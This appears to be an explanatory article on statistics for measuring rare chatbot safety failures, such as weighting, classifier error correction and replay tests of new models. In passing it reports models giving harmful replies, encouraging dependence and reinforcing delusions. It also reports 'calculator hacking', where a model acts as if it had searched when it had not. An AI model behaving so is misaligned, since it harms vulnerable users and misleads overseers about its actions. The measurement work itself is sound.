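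A simple check is to calculate how much of the estimate comes from the failure with the largest weight. In the equal-allocation sample with one ordinary failure, that conversation accounts for two-thirds of the estimate. If the provider gives every conversation at least a 1-in-1,000 chance of being sampled, no single failure can add more than 0.1 percentage points, which is still five times the true rate. Guaranteeing that minimum would require about 1,000 labels.

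Effective sample size summarises how uneven the weights are. If *w* is a conversation's weight:

effective sample size = (sum of *w*)² / (sum of *w*²)

The effective sample size equals the number of labels when all the weights are the same and approaches one when a single weight is far larger than all the others combined. For the equal-allocation sample of 10,000 labels, it is about 5,050.

That figure is only a rough guide, because the formula doesn't take into account what the evaluator is measuring. For something equally common in both strata, such as conversations in French, the 10,000 labels give about as much precision as 5,050 from a simple random sample. For the failure rate, they give about as much as 10,000 from a simple random sample, because heavy use accounts for half of all failures and the evaluator has labelled all the heavy use.

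A high effective sample size can also be falsely reassuring, because the formula uses only the weights in the sample. If the design almost never selects one kind of failure, the sample will probably contain none of that kind, and the remaining weights will look even. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) use the measure when applying importance sampling to language models in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, but they warn that it cannot show that the sample covers every way an event can happen.

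Some evaluators trim extreme weights to a maximum, which can make the estimate steadier but biases it. Suppose the evaluator caps the ordinary weight at 50 and still divides by a million conversations. The expected estimate falls from 0.020% to 0.0125%, because the cap removes most of the weight on ordinary failures. If the evaluator instead divides by the sum of the trimmed weights, the expected estimate rises to 0.049%, because heavy use now makes up about 2% of the weighted sample instead of 0.5%. One ordinary failure still moves that version by almost 0.02 percentage points, so trimming has hardly made it steadier. An evaluator who trims should choose the cap before seeing the labels and publish the untrimmed estimate too.

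Weighting cannot correct for the absence of a group that had no chance of selection, because the group's weight would be one divided by zero. This is often true of temporary chats and the conversations of users who opted out. It is also true of all unflagged conversations if a provider labels only what its filters flag. The evaluator can look for such gaps by comparing the sum of the weights with the provider's own count of traffic. If the weights add up to 1,000,000 and the provider counted 1,250,000 conversations, a fifth of them had no chance of selection. Multiplying every weight by 1.25 would make the totals match but leave the estimated failure rate unchanged.

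### Many conversations from the same people

The standard errors so far treat conversations as independent. But conversations from the same user tend to be alike, because the user returns to the same subjects and the chatbot may remember earlier conversations. The intraclass correlation measures this resemblance. It is 0 if two conversations from the same user are no more alike than two from different users, and 1 if each user's conversations all have the same result.

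If each user contributes *m* conversations and the correlation is ρ, the sampling variance is larger than for independent conversations by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Suppose the 5,000 heavy-use conversations come from 250 users with 20 each, and the correlation is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2, or 4.8, so the conversations carry as much information as about 1,040 independent ones. The standard error of the heavy-use rate rises from 0.2 to about 0.4 percentage points.

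When every conversation counted as independent, the 0.8-point gap between the two models' heavy-use rates was about 2.6 times its standard error. If each model's sample comes from a separate group of 250 users with this correlation, the gap is only about 1.2 times its standard error, so chance could easily explain it.

Reading more conversations from the same 250 users would not help much, because even an unlimited number from each would be worth at most 250 / 0.2 = 1,250 independent conversations. Taking four conversations from each of 1,250 users would use the same 5,000 labels and be worth about 3,125.

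The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, and a real evaluator would have to estimate it or avoid the formula by resampling users. To resample, a program draws 250 users at random from the sample, allowing repeats, and keeps all the conversations of each user it draws. It then recalculates the weighted failure rate, and repeats this about a thousand times. The spread of the results estimates the standard error, allowing for both clustering and uneven weights. Clustering is a bigger problem when some users have hundreds of conversations.

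### When the sample contains no failures

A sample with no failures gives an estimated failure rate of zero and a standard error of zero, which makes the result look certain. The evaluator should report an upper limit instead. If the true failure rate is *r*, the chance that *n* independent conversations contain no failures is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*, so 3/*n* is an approximate 95% upper limit on the rate, known as the rule of three.

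A proportional sample contains only about 50 heavy-use conversations. If none of them fails, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%, three times the actual 2% in the invented population. To lower that upper limit to one in 10,000, the evaluator would need 30,000 conversations without a failure.

The rule also applies to the ordinary half of the equal-allocation sample, which contains no failures 61% of the time. When it contains none, the overall estimate is 0.010%, but the ordinary failure rate could be as high as 3/5,000, or 0.06%. Adding the heavy-use failures gives an upper limit of about 0.07% for the overall rate, seven times the estimate.

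Clustering weakens the evidence further. If the 50 conversations came from ten users with five each, and the correlation were again 0.2, they would provide as much information as about 28 independent ones, and the limit would rise to roughly 11%. The evaluator can't estimate the correlation from a sample without failures, so they have to take it from other data or assume a cautious value.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, give a similar example from testing. They trained a small open model to write a more secure piece of code, then tested whether insecure answers had become rarer. Two thousand runs of each version typically produce no failures, so the rule of three gives both the same upper limit of 0.15% on the failure rate. Establishing that the trained version failed less often took a few hundred thousand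 runs in total.

### Rare inputs and rare outputs

Weighting conversations corrects for how often different situations occur. But language models choose their words partly at random, so the same message can get a safe reply once and an unsafe one the next time. A failure can be rare because few users send a message that triggers it, or because the model seldom gives a bad reply to a common message. The overall rate combines the two:

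overall failure rate = sum over inputs of (share of traffic × chance of an unsafe reply to that input)

The 2% failure rate in heavy use could mean that the model always fails in 2% of conversations, or that it has a 2% chance of failing in every one. A test that generates one reply per conversation cannot distinguish these cases. If the evaluator generated 50 replies to each conversation, the model would fail every time in the same 2% of conversations in the first case, and at least once in about 64% of them in the second. Looking for what the failing conversations have in common would help the provider only in the first case.

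Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimated how often a random input leads a small model to produce a particular word, for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The models always chose the most likely next word, so all the variation came from the inputs. Earlier methods that searched directly among inputs often found no trigger and returned an estimate of zero. Their own method was generally more accurate when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, an older method that tended to overestimate did better. An evaluator choosing between such methods should therefore first decide which error would do more damage.

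### Estimating the chance of a harmful reply to one prompt

A model can look safer than it is when its harmful outputs are rare. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five open models 313 harmful requests from a public test set. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B wrote one reply to each, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave harmful replies to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers randomly sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests received at least one harmful reply. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 64%, a difference between the models that one reply per request did not show.

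Drawing 10,000 replies to every prompt is expensive, so the researchers used importance sampling. They sample from a proposal model, a less safe version of the model under test that produces harmful replies more often, and then correct for the difference. The procedure, which they published in April, has five steps:

1. The researchers alter the original model's internal activity to create several possible proposal models, and blend each with the original so that it doesn't drift too far away.
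2. They try these on some of the prompts and choose the one they expect to give the steadiest estimates.
3. The chosen model writes, for example, 1,000 replies to a prompt.
4. Another language model judges whether each reply is harmful.
5. The researchers multiply each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal model. They add up these weights and divide by the total number of replies, including the harmless ones.

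Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply to some prompt once in 10,000 times, while the proposal does so half the time. If every harmful reply is 5,000 times as likely under the proposal, each gets a weight of 1/5,000, or 0.0002. Among 1,000 replies from the proposal, about 500 are harmful, and 500 × 0.0002 / 1,000 gives the correct rate, 0.0001. Drawing 1,000 replies from the original model would most likely produce no harmful ones.

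The proposal must be able to produce every harmful reply that the original could, for the same reason that no conversation can have a zero chance of selection. Blending in the original model ensures this in principle, but the proposal may still produce some harmful replies too rarely. Suppose the original gives a second kind of harmful reply as often as the first, once in 10,000 times, but the proposal gives it only once in 100,000. The true risk is now twice as high, but 1,000 replies from the proposal have a 99% chance of containing none of the second kind. If one does appear, its weight of 10 raises the estimate to about 1%, fifty times the true risk.

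Long replies make extreme weights more likely, because a reply's probability is the product of the probabilities of its successive words or word fragments. If the original model were 5% more likely than the proposal to choose each of 200 words, the reply's weight would be about 17,000.

Labelling mistakes also become more serious. In the example, a typical harmless reply has a weight of about 2, so if the judge wrongly marked one as harmful, it would add 0.2 percentage points to the estimate, when the true risk is only 0.01%. It would be sensible to have a person check the harmful labels with the largest weights first.

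Angell and colleagues report that their estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. With 500 replies, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts in reply to harmless but leading questions, and it reduced the number of replies needed most when these were rare. But they checked their estimates against 10,000 direct samples per prompt, which would contain only one harmful reply on average at a rate of one in 10,000. The evidence is therefore weakest for the rarest replies, where the method would be most useful. For one prompt, the method gives a probability of five in a trillion, which is too low to check by direct sampling in practice.

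The chance of a harmful reply to one prompt may also be a poor guide to what users will experience, because they may word the same request differently. The researchers had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated chance of a harmful reply rose from about one in eight million with the original wording to 28% with the most dangerous one.

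To predict the risk from new prompts, Angell and colleagues used the estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to forecast the worst risk among the others. If 1% of possible prompts exceed some level of risk, the chance that at least one of 100 new prompts does so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The forecasts were accurate, but the researchers split the reworded requests at random, so versions of the same request could appear in both groups. Predicting the risk from requests on untested subjects would be harder.

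Outside evaluators usually can't use the method on commercial chatbots because it requires access to the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. The researchers also tested only single prompts, in small fixed sets, with models that do not reason at length before answering. They suggest adding a simulated user for conversations of several turns, because each reply affects what the person writes next. An evaluator could more easily take a real conversation up to some point and estimate the risk in the next reply, although the study tested nothing with such a long history.

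### Later methods

Three methods from September and October 2026 deal with different weaknesses of this approach. Yang and colleagues train the proposal model gradually and don't need any examples of the rare event, but they do need a measurable signal that points towards it. For events rarer than one in ten million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even counting the computing used for training. Most of these events were the appearance of a particular word in a short passage by a small model, chosen because the researchers could calculate the true probabilities. For more common events, training can use more computing than it saves. Estimating the chance that three common words would appear in a certain order, about one in 400, took roughly 60 times as much computing as direct sampling.

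Reichherzer and colleagues make failures common by reversing the change that safety training made to the model's predictions. They measure the failure rate with that change reversed, then extrapolate back to the trained model. Thirty-seven of the 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the rates from direct sampling. The tests covered only short coding tasks on one small model.

They also tried reweighting the same samples. On one task, the samples contained none of the failing programs that direct sampling had found. The reweighted estimate was less than a fiftieth of the true rate, while the extrapolated estimate was only 31% too high. When the samples contained matches for at least 90% of the failures found by direct sampling, reweighting was more accurate than extrapolation. An evaluator would not know which case applied, because finding out requires the direct sampling that both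 methods are meant to avoid. But a large gap between the two estimates would be a reason to investigate.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples from the original model rather than a less safe one. The model writes many replies at once and pauses at intervals. At each pause, a program groups the unfinished replies by how likely they seem to end in harm, then copies some replies in the likelier groups and drops some from crowded ones. It adjusts their weights so that each group's total stays the same, which keeps the final estimate unbiased even if the grouping is poor.

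Liu and colleagues compared the new method with the April method, using about 1,000 replies per run. For requests about illegal goods, direct sampling gave a harmful-reply rate of 0.25%. The April method estimated 0.57%, an error of 129%. Its effective sample size among harmful replies was 1, so a single reply determined the result. The new method estimated 0.31%, but its effective sample size was only 1.6. Each result is an average of five runs, so the comparison favours the new method but doesn't show that either method is reliable at this sample size.

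Sampling from the original model also helps when the definition of harm changes. In a test with toxic stories, the researchers collected samples using a strict definition and then reused them with a broader one. The April method's estimate was 58% too low because its proposal had concentrated on stories that met the strict definition. The new method's errors ranged from about 1% to 14%. Reusing samples this way could help companies that expect their definitions of distress or unsafe advice to keep changing.

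To turn such estimates into a rate for a whole service, an evaluator must also account for who sends which prompts. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) does this for deliberate attempts to bypass a model's safeguards by multiplying the attacks' success rate by the share of users who attack. If 0.1% of users are attackers and 5% to 25% of their attempts succeed, the overall rate is between 0.005% and 0.025%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this simple scaling does not model how users behave.

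The calculation also assumes that everyone else contributes almost nothing to the total. That would be a poor assumption for heavy use, because it would treat a person in distress who isn't attacking the model as having almost no risk of getting an unsafe reply. An evaluator could instead multiply each stratum's share of traffic by the average chance of an unsafe reply to conversations sampled from it, then add the results.

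## Finding and labelling rare cases with classifiers

Sampling weights correct for how an evaluator chose the conversations, but not for wrong labels. Someone still has to decide which conversations involve a person in danger or an unsafe reply. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, only about seven of 10,000 randomly chosen weekly users' histories would come from such people.

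Providers therefore search in two stages. A screening classifier, often a small, cheap language model, goes through all the traffic and picks out anything that might be relevant. A stronger model or a person then labels what it picked out. Sharma and colleagues used this design for their 1.5 million Claude conversations. Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 screened every conversation and kept 110,233, or 7.35%. The larger, more expensive Claude Opus 4.5 rated only those.

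Phang and colleagues also used two tiers of classifiers to find emotional cues. Five broad classifiers first checked a whole conversation for themes such as loneliness or dependence. A narrower classifier, such as the one for pet names, ran only if a related broad classifier had flagged the conversation. Otherwise, the software recorded the cue as absent. Both designs count anything the first stage misses as harmless.

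### Precision, recall and specificity

Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of real cases that a classifier flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, so a specificity of 99.9% means a false alarm rate of 0.1%. Precision is the share of flagged interactions that are real cases. Unlike the other two measures, precision depends directly on how common the cases are.

Suppose a service has a million users, 0.07% of them show signs of psychosis or mania, and the screen has 90% recall and 99.9% specificity.

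| | Users with signs | Users without signs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 630 | 999 | 1,629 |
| Not flagged | 70 | 998,301 | 998,371 |
| All | 700 | 999,300 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 1,629 flags, 630 are correct, a precision of 39%. Most flags are wrong, even though the screen wrongly flags only one in 1,000 healthy users, because there are over 1,400 times as many healthy users as ill ones. The apparent rate, or share of users flagged, is 0.16%, more than twice the true rate.

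This screen is still very useful for finding people. A reviewer who read all 1,629 flagged histories would find 630 cases, compared with about one in the same number of random histories. But the raw count of flags is a poor measure of prevalence.

The same screen would have 99% precision in a stratum where 10% of users showed signs. An evaluator who applied that figure to all users would seriously overestimate the screen's precision.

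OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote to its estimates, which compares it to testing for a rare disease. The company has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases. Its announcement gives neither precision nor recall for the classifiers behind the 0.07%. If that figure is an uncorrected rate, the true prevalence would be about 0.02% for a classifier with 90% recall and a false alarm rate of 0.05%, or 0.14% for one that raised no false alarms but caught only half of the cases.

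### Correcting the apparent rate

An evaluator who knows a classifier's error rates can work backwards from the apparent rate to the true one. Real cases contribute flags at a rate equal to recall, and everyone else contributes them at the false alarm rate:

apparent rate = recall × true rate + false alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

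corrected rate = (apparent rate − false alarm rate) / (recall − false alarm rate)

In the example, this is (0.1629% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%), which recovers the true rate of 0.07%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies the formula to language models that grade other models' output. The evaluator estimates both error rates from a calibration set of examples that people have also labelled.

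The correction works well only if those error rates are accurate. The table shows the result when the evaluator assumes a specificity of 99.9% but the true figure differs slightly.

| Actual specificity | Users flagged per million | "Corrected" prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 99.97% | 930 | −0.008% |
| 99.95% | 1,130 | 0.014% |
| 99.9% | 1,629 | 0.070% |
| 99.8% | 2,629 | 0.181% |

If specificity is really 99.8%, the corrected figure of 0.181% is about 2.6 times too high. If it is 99.97%, the estimate is negative, which *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes will happen whenever the apparent rate is below the assumed false alarm rate. The first error is harder to notice, because 0.181% looks plausible while a negative prevalence is obviously wrong.

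Errors in recall matter much less here. If the screen caught 80% of cases instead of the assumed 90%, the corrected rate would be 0.062%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff at the image-sharing service Pinterest write labelling prompts mainly to keep false positives down, and apply the correction once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the example, the false positive rate is about six-tenths of the measured rate.

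Measuring such a low false alarm rate takes many labels. A calibration set of 1,000 healthy users would contain one false alarm on average if specificity were 99.9% and two if it were 99.8%, so the evaluator could hardly tell these specificities apart. To estimate a false alarm rate of 0.1% with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points, the evaluator would need about 100,000 healthy users with reliable labels.

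Poor recall makes the correction even more fragile. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator is small. An error of 0.01 percentage points in the false alarm rate moves the estimate by about 0.011 points at 90% recall and by 0.05 points at 20% recall.

The uncertainty can also be too large to tell two models or test conditions apart. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) separately corrected the rates in two conditions of an interactive test. After allowing for uncertainty in the scorer's error rates, the difference could be anywhere from about −15 to +20 percentage points, so the test could not show which condition had the higher rate.

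Prediction-powered inference is an alternative. People label a random calibration sample of users, and the evaluator adjusts the rate they find up or down depending on whether the classifier flags a larger or smaller share of users in the full traffic than in that sample. This doesn't require a separate estimate of specificity, but the calibration sample still has to contain some cases. A random sample of 10,000 users would contain about seven, and the standard error from the human labels alone would be about 38% of the true rate. Adding this classifier's flags would reduce it to about 31% at best.

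### Checking what the screen left out

If people can read everything the screen flags, the evaluator doesn't need to know the false alarm rate. In the example, reviewers would read the 1,629 flagged histories and confirm 630 cases. The remaining uncertainty is how many cases are among the 998,371 users whom the screen did not flag. The evaluator can estimate this by labelling a random sample of them:

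estimated cases = confirmed cases among flagged users + (cases found in the unflagged sample × unflagged users / size of that sample)

This is the weighted estimate from the previous section, with the flagged and unflagged users as two strata. If reviewers label 10,000 unflagged users, each one represents about 100. On average, the sample would include 0.7 of the 70 missed cases, so reviewers would find none about half the time. If they find none, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 300 missed cases, which puts prevalence between 0.063% and 0.093%. This range is far narrower than the one in the table of slightly wrong specificities.

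An evaluator who skips the unflagged sample can report only a minimum rate. They also can't tell whether a falling rate means fewer people are in distress or people have started using words the screen doesn't detect.

Sharma and colleagues checked their Haiku screen on 5,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. They ran the full Opus classification on all of them, including those the screen would have dropped. The screen excluded 78.4% of the conversations but only 12.07% of those that Opus rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. It was more likely to drop mild cases than serious ones.

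If the screen also missed 12% of severe cases in the main sample, the published rate of severe reality distortion potential would rise only slightly, from 0.076% to about 0.086%. But the screen kept 21.6% of rated conversations and only 7.35% of the main sample, so the two are different mixes and its recall may not have been the same in both.

The screen removed about 1,389,000 conversations from the main sample, so small errors also matter. If one in 1,200 of those conversations had severe reality distortion potential, they would roughly double the total of about 1,140 severe cases. At that rate, the roughly 3,920 discarded conversations in the check would contain about three such cases. A random sample of 30,000 discarded conversations from the main traffic would be a much better test.

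The check used Opus as its reference, so it could not find cases that both models missed. The screen also removes conversations in which users show malicious intent, because the researchers did not want to count a refusal to help them as disempowerment. That exclusion is reasonable for their question, but a provider looking for people at risk of violence would need a different screen.

Dobi and colleagues describe a system at Pinterest in which an item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and its risk score. A small constant added to every score keeps that chance above zero, and new items without a score receive a typical one. A language model, not the risk score, then labels the sampled items. Pinterest measures views of images and videos, but a chatbot provider could select conversations in the same way.

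Pinterest also estimates the labeller's error rates on items sampled the same way, since risky content may be harder to label than ordinary content. When the measured rate jumps, the company relabels the same items and sends the most influential positives to experts before accepting that the rise is real.

### False flags in long conversations

False flags accumulate with length when one flagged message is enough to mark a conversation. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of messages, the chance of a false flag in a conversation of *n* messages is:

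1 − 0.999ⁿ

If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages, and its errors are independent, the chance that a harmless conversation contains at least one flagged message is 0.4% for four messages and 39% for 500. If ordinary conversations had four messages and heavy-use conversations had 500, heavy use would appear about a hundred times as dangerous even if no conversation contained a real case. Counting flagged users instead of flagged conversations has the same problem. Someone who sends 500 harmless messages in a week, spread over dozens of short conversations, also has a 39% chance of being wrongly flagged.

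Phang and colleagues tested an adjustment for this on the conversations from their 28-day trial. Instead of giving a conversation a score of one for any flag, they calculated how likely a fixed number of its messages, drawn at random, would be to include a flag. If a conversation has *N* labelled messages, *m* of them flagged, and the draw takes *K*, the score is:

adjusted score = 1 − C(*N* − *m*, *K*) / C(*N*, *K*)

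C(*N*, *K*) is the number of ways to choose *K* messages from *N*. Conversations with fewer than *K* messages keep the original score of one or zero. With *K* set to 10, a single flag gives a 20-message conversation a score of 0.5 but a 500-message conversation only 0.02. With 50 flags, the 500-message conversation would score about 0.65. In the example with no real cases, the average score for the 500-message conversations would fall from 39% to 1%, compared with 0.4% for the short ones.

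After the adjustment, participants who used ChatGPT most still triggered the classifiers more often, but the gap was smaller. Longer conversations therefore explain only part of the link between heavy use and emotional cues in the trial. The main results somewhat overstate the difference because they use the unadjusted scores, which the researchers considered simpler to interpret.

For the platform data, Phang and colleagues gave the classifier a whole conversation in a single query. This stops errors on individual messages from adding up, though a longer transcript may contain more text that the classifier could misread.

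The adjustment suits repeated behaviour, such as affectionate language, much better than rare emergencies. One message announcing a suicide plan would also score 0.02 in a 500-message conversation. For emergencies, having someone read every flagged message makes more sense. If 5,000 heavy-use conversations had 500 messages each, the classifier would produce about 2,500 false flags, which a small team could check.

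### Risks that no single message shows

Message-level labels can also make heavy use look safer than it is by missing harm that builds up over many replies. The labelling model that Moore and colleagues used, for example, was given only the three messages before the one it was labelling.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) gives evidence of how much such labels miss. The study tested an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore, and compared its automatic checks with human reviewers who read whole test conversations. The checks caught some faults that were visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic or an answer in the wrong language. They rarely caught faults that were visible only by comparing several turns. In one test, a customer with dairy products in the cart mentioned a dairy allergy and asked to confirm the order anyway.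 Scoring the tone of the final reply would not reveal the conflict between the allergy and the order.

In one batch of 100 conversations, the automatic gate flagged none, while the reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. The Rogan–Gladen correction can't estimate the true defect rate if the gate never flags anything, because recall and the false alarm rate are then both zero and the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

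However, the language model had flagged many of the problems. It wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of the notes concerned order confirmations or cart contents. The scoring sheet had no category for these, so the model filed 113 of them under "brand voice". The gate did not use the scores and responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules.

This is a small company's study of its own ordering agent, and its figures don't measure how often chatbots miss a mental health crisis. But a safety team could easily make the same mistake. If the team's labels cover only suicide, violence and sexual content, a model that detects a chatbot reinforcing someone's delusion may have no label for it.

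Gradual failures can also reverse a comparison between two models. In the invented population, the current model fails in 2% of heavy-use conversations and its replacement in 2.8%. Suppose the classifier catches 90% of the current model's failures but only 60% of the replacement's, which build up more slowly. Without false alarms, the measured rates would be 1.8% and 1.68%, so the replacement would look safer despite failing more often. The Rogan–Gladen correction would fix this only if the evaluator measured recall separately for each model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that reusing a calibration set assumes the judge makes the same errors on both models.

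Giving the labeller more context is the obvious remedy. Sharma and colleagues let Opus read whole conversations, which should reveal a belief that grows over 50 exchanges in one conversation but miss one that grows gradually across 50 conversations. For linked accounts, a provider could have a model or a person label a month of one user's conversations together. The provider could test this method on donated histories from people known to have been harmed, to see how many of them it would have caught and how early.

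### How well the labels held up

Moore and colleagues checked by hand the user messages that a model had flagged. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged as suicidal (85% precision), but only 82 of the 133 flagged as violent (62%). Without this check, the model's counts would have overstated suicidal messages by 17% and violent ones by 62%.

Reaching 85% precision required a very low false alarm rate. If users wrote about half of the 391,562 messages, the model wrongly marked only one user message in 16,000 as suicidal. To achieve this, the researchers accepted only scores of nine or ten out of ten, while a seven was enough for most other codes.

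A high cut-off tends to miss more cases, and you can't tell how many by reviewing only flagged messages. If one in every 1,000 unflagged user messages were suicidal, the model would have missed almost 200, nearly three times as many as the researchers confirmed. The 69 and 82 are therefore best read as minimum counts.

Moore and colleagues tested the other codes only on small samples, comparing the model's label with the majority view of three human readers. Among 280 messages drawn at random, ten for each code, the model found the code in 49 and the readers found it in 25. Both found it in only 19. On average, the model applied the codes about twice as often as the readers did.

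Some of the study's percentages are much more reliable than others. The readers agreed with the model on 13 of the 14 messages it labelled as a chatbot claiming or implying sentience, so the published 21.2% looks reasonable. They agreed on only four of the 13 it labelled as giving the user or conversation grand significance. If that proportion held across the whole dataset, the published 37.5% would fall to about 12%, although 13 messages are too few for a reliable correction. The readers were unanimous on only 12 of the 20 messages they examined for this code, which suggests that the definition is part of the problem. The researchers recommend using their tool only for broad statistics or to filter messages before people label them.

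Sharma and colleagues had one person rate 50 conversations on seven scales, giving 350 ratings. Opus chose the same level as the person in 74% of cases and was within one level in 96%. The 96% figure offers limited reassurance about the headline rates, which count only severe cases, because it treats a confusion between "moderate" and "severe" as a success.

Opus found severe reality distortion potential in about 1% of the conversations that passed the screen. A sample of fifty conversations can't rule out a false alarm rate that high, since even a perfect result would leave an upper limit of about 6% on that rate. The detailed summaries of severe conversations make it unlikely that most were false alarms, but the true rate of severe cases could still differ considerably from 0.076%.

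The researchers did even less testing of the labels for users who had actually adopted a false belief. They adjusted the instructions until the model's output matched their own judgement on a handful of examples. They argue that a classifier prone to false alarms would have produced many obvious mistakes while they searched for those examples. That is some evidence, but the resulting figure of 0.048% is a likely minimum, as they describe it, only if false alarms were rarer than missed cases.

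Phang and colleagues checked each emotional classifier against a small internal set of examples and present the results as general patterns. Among about 400 users, those who called ChatGPT a friend in the survey tended to trigger the classifiers more often. This supports using the classifiers to compare groups of users, but doesn't show that any particular percentage is correct.

OpenAI reports that psychiatrists and psychologists who reviewed more than 1,800 model responses to serious mental health situations agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. These figures concern the failure rate and are not evidence for or against the 0.07% prevalence estimate, because the reviewers did not judge whether users were at risk.

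Disagreement between clinicians matters when the differences between models are small. Suppose two clinicians disagree about a quarter of the time, and each departs from the consensus independently and at the same rate for safe and unsafe replies. Each would be wrong about 15% of the time. If a model truly failed in 2% of conversations, one such clinician would report a failure rate of about 16%. Clinicians would probably agree more about ordinary replies than about these difficult ones, so the real distortion should be smaller. But to distinguish 2% from 2.8%, an evaluator still needs several clinicians to label each apparent failure and a random sample of the replies that looked safe.

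## Testing the model in long conversations

Even perfectly labelled telemetry covers only models that people have already used, so a provider deciding whether to release a new model has no record of how it behaves in heavy use. The most dangerous situations are also rare in an old model's records. In the invented population, a million conversations include 100 heavy-use failures, and perhaps two or three of those involve someone close to acting on a suicide plan, which is too few to compare two models. Evaluators therefore also put the model into long or difficult conversations themselves and grade its replies.

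Some safety tests consist of a single message and a single reply, which is enough only if safeguards work equally well at any length. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long exchanges. An article in *JMIR Mental Health* (2026) argues that risk builds over the course of a conversation. If that is right, evaluators have to examine how replies change between the first message and the hundredth.

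### Replaying a sample of recent traffic

A replay test gives a model the earlier part of a real conversation and grades the response it generates next. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation is a replay test that uses recent ChatGPT traffic to predict a new model's behaviour. Before the grading, an automated audit searches the new model's replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet listed. Williams and colleagues then finalise the grading instructions and record a forecast rate for each kind of misbehaviour.

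The study's 1.3 million conversations came from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For comparison, the researchers used OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real messages that had led earlier models to misbehave. In 92% of cases, the simulation correctly predicted whether a type of banned content would become more or less common, compared with 54% for the challenging prompts.

These percentages cover only the 13 cases in which the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, so they represent 12 correct predictions against seven. Across all 27 cases, the simulation got 20 right and the challenging prompts got 16. A provider can't know before release which rates will change a lot, so the comparison across all 27 is closer to what it could expect in practice.

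According to OpenAI, forecasts of the rates were off by a median factor of 1.5. But the GPT-5.4 forecasts were poor for the three kinds of misbehaviour that matter most to heavy and vulnerable users. The table shows unsafe replies per 100,000.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging harmful dependence on the chatbot | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
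| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 5.0 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

In all three rows, assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have been more accurate than the forecast. Chance may explain the errors in the second and third rows. The sample of GPT-5.2 traffic contained about 200,000 conversations, so a forecast of 3.1 per 100,000 is based on roughly six replies. The error in the first row is harder to excuse. A provider relying on that forecast would have expected encouragement of dependence to fall slightly, but it rose to two and a half times the old rate.

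Williams and colleagues found that their largest errors came mainly from differences between the test environment and the real product, such as how the model's tools behaved. The worst error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They forecast a rate of 1.7 per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2. OpenAI should be able to fix much of this through better engineering.

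Grading a single reply is a deeper limitation. Williams and colleagues call their method a single-turn approximation because it can't capture how a user and the new model would adapt to each other. They simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates. That is reassuring about rates over all traffic, but the model could behave quite differently in heavy use without affecting those rates much.

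Suppose each reply from an old model has a 0.1% chance of leading the user and model into a shared false belief, though the reply itself looks harmless. After 100 replies, this will have happened in about 9.5% of conversations. If a new model has a 0.3% chance per reply, it will have happened in about 26% of the new model's own conversations by then. Once a conversation contains a shared false belief, either model's next reply has a 5% chance of being unsafe. Otherwise, neither model gives unsafe replies.

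If an evaluator replays the old model's conversations at that point, both models will fail about 0.5% of the time. But the new model would fail 1.3% of the time in conversations it had conducted from the start. The replay doesn't show this difference because the old model wrote all the replies that could have changed the conversation's course. It would also miss the improvement if a new model prevented the false belief from forming.

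Stratified sampling would help a replay find rare catastrophic failures, but Williams and colleagues warn that it would not be enough if a new feature creates a danger that old conversations never trigger. One example might be a new voice that people find much easier to confide in.

### The public version

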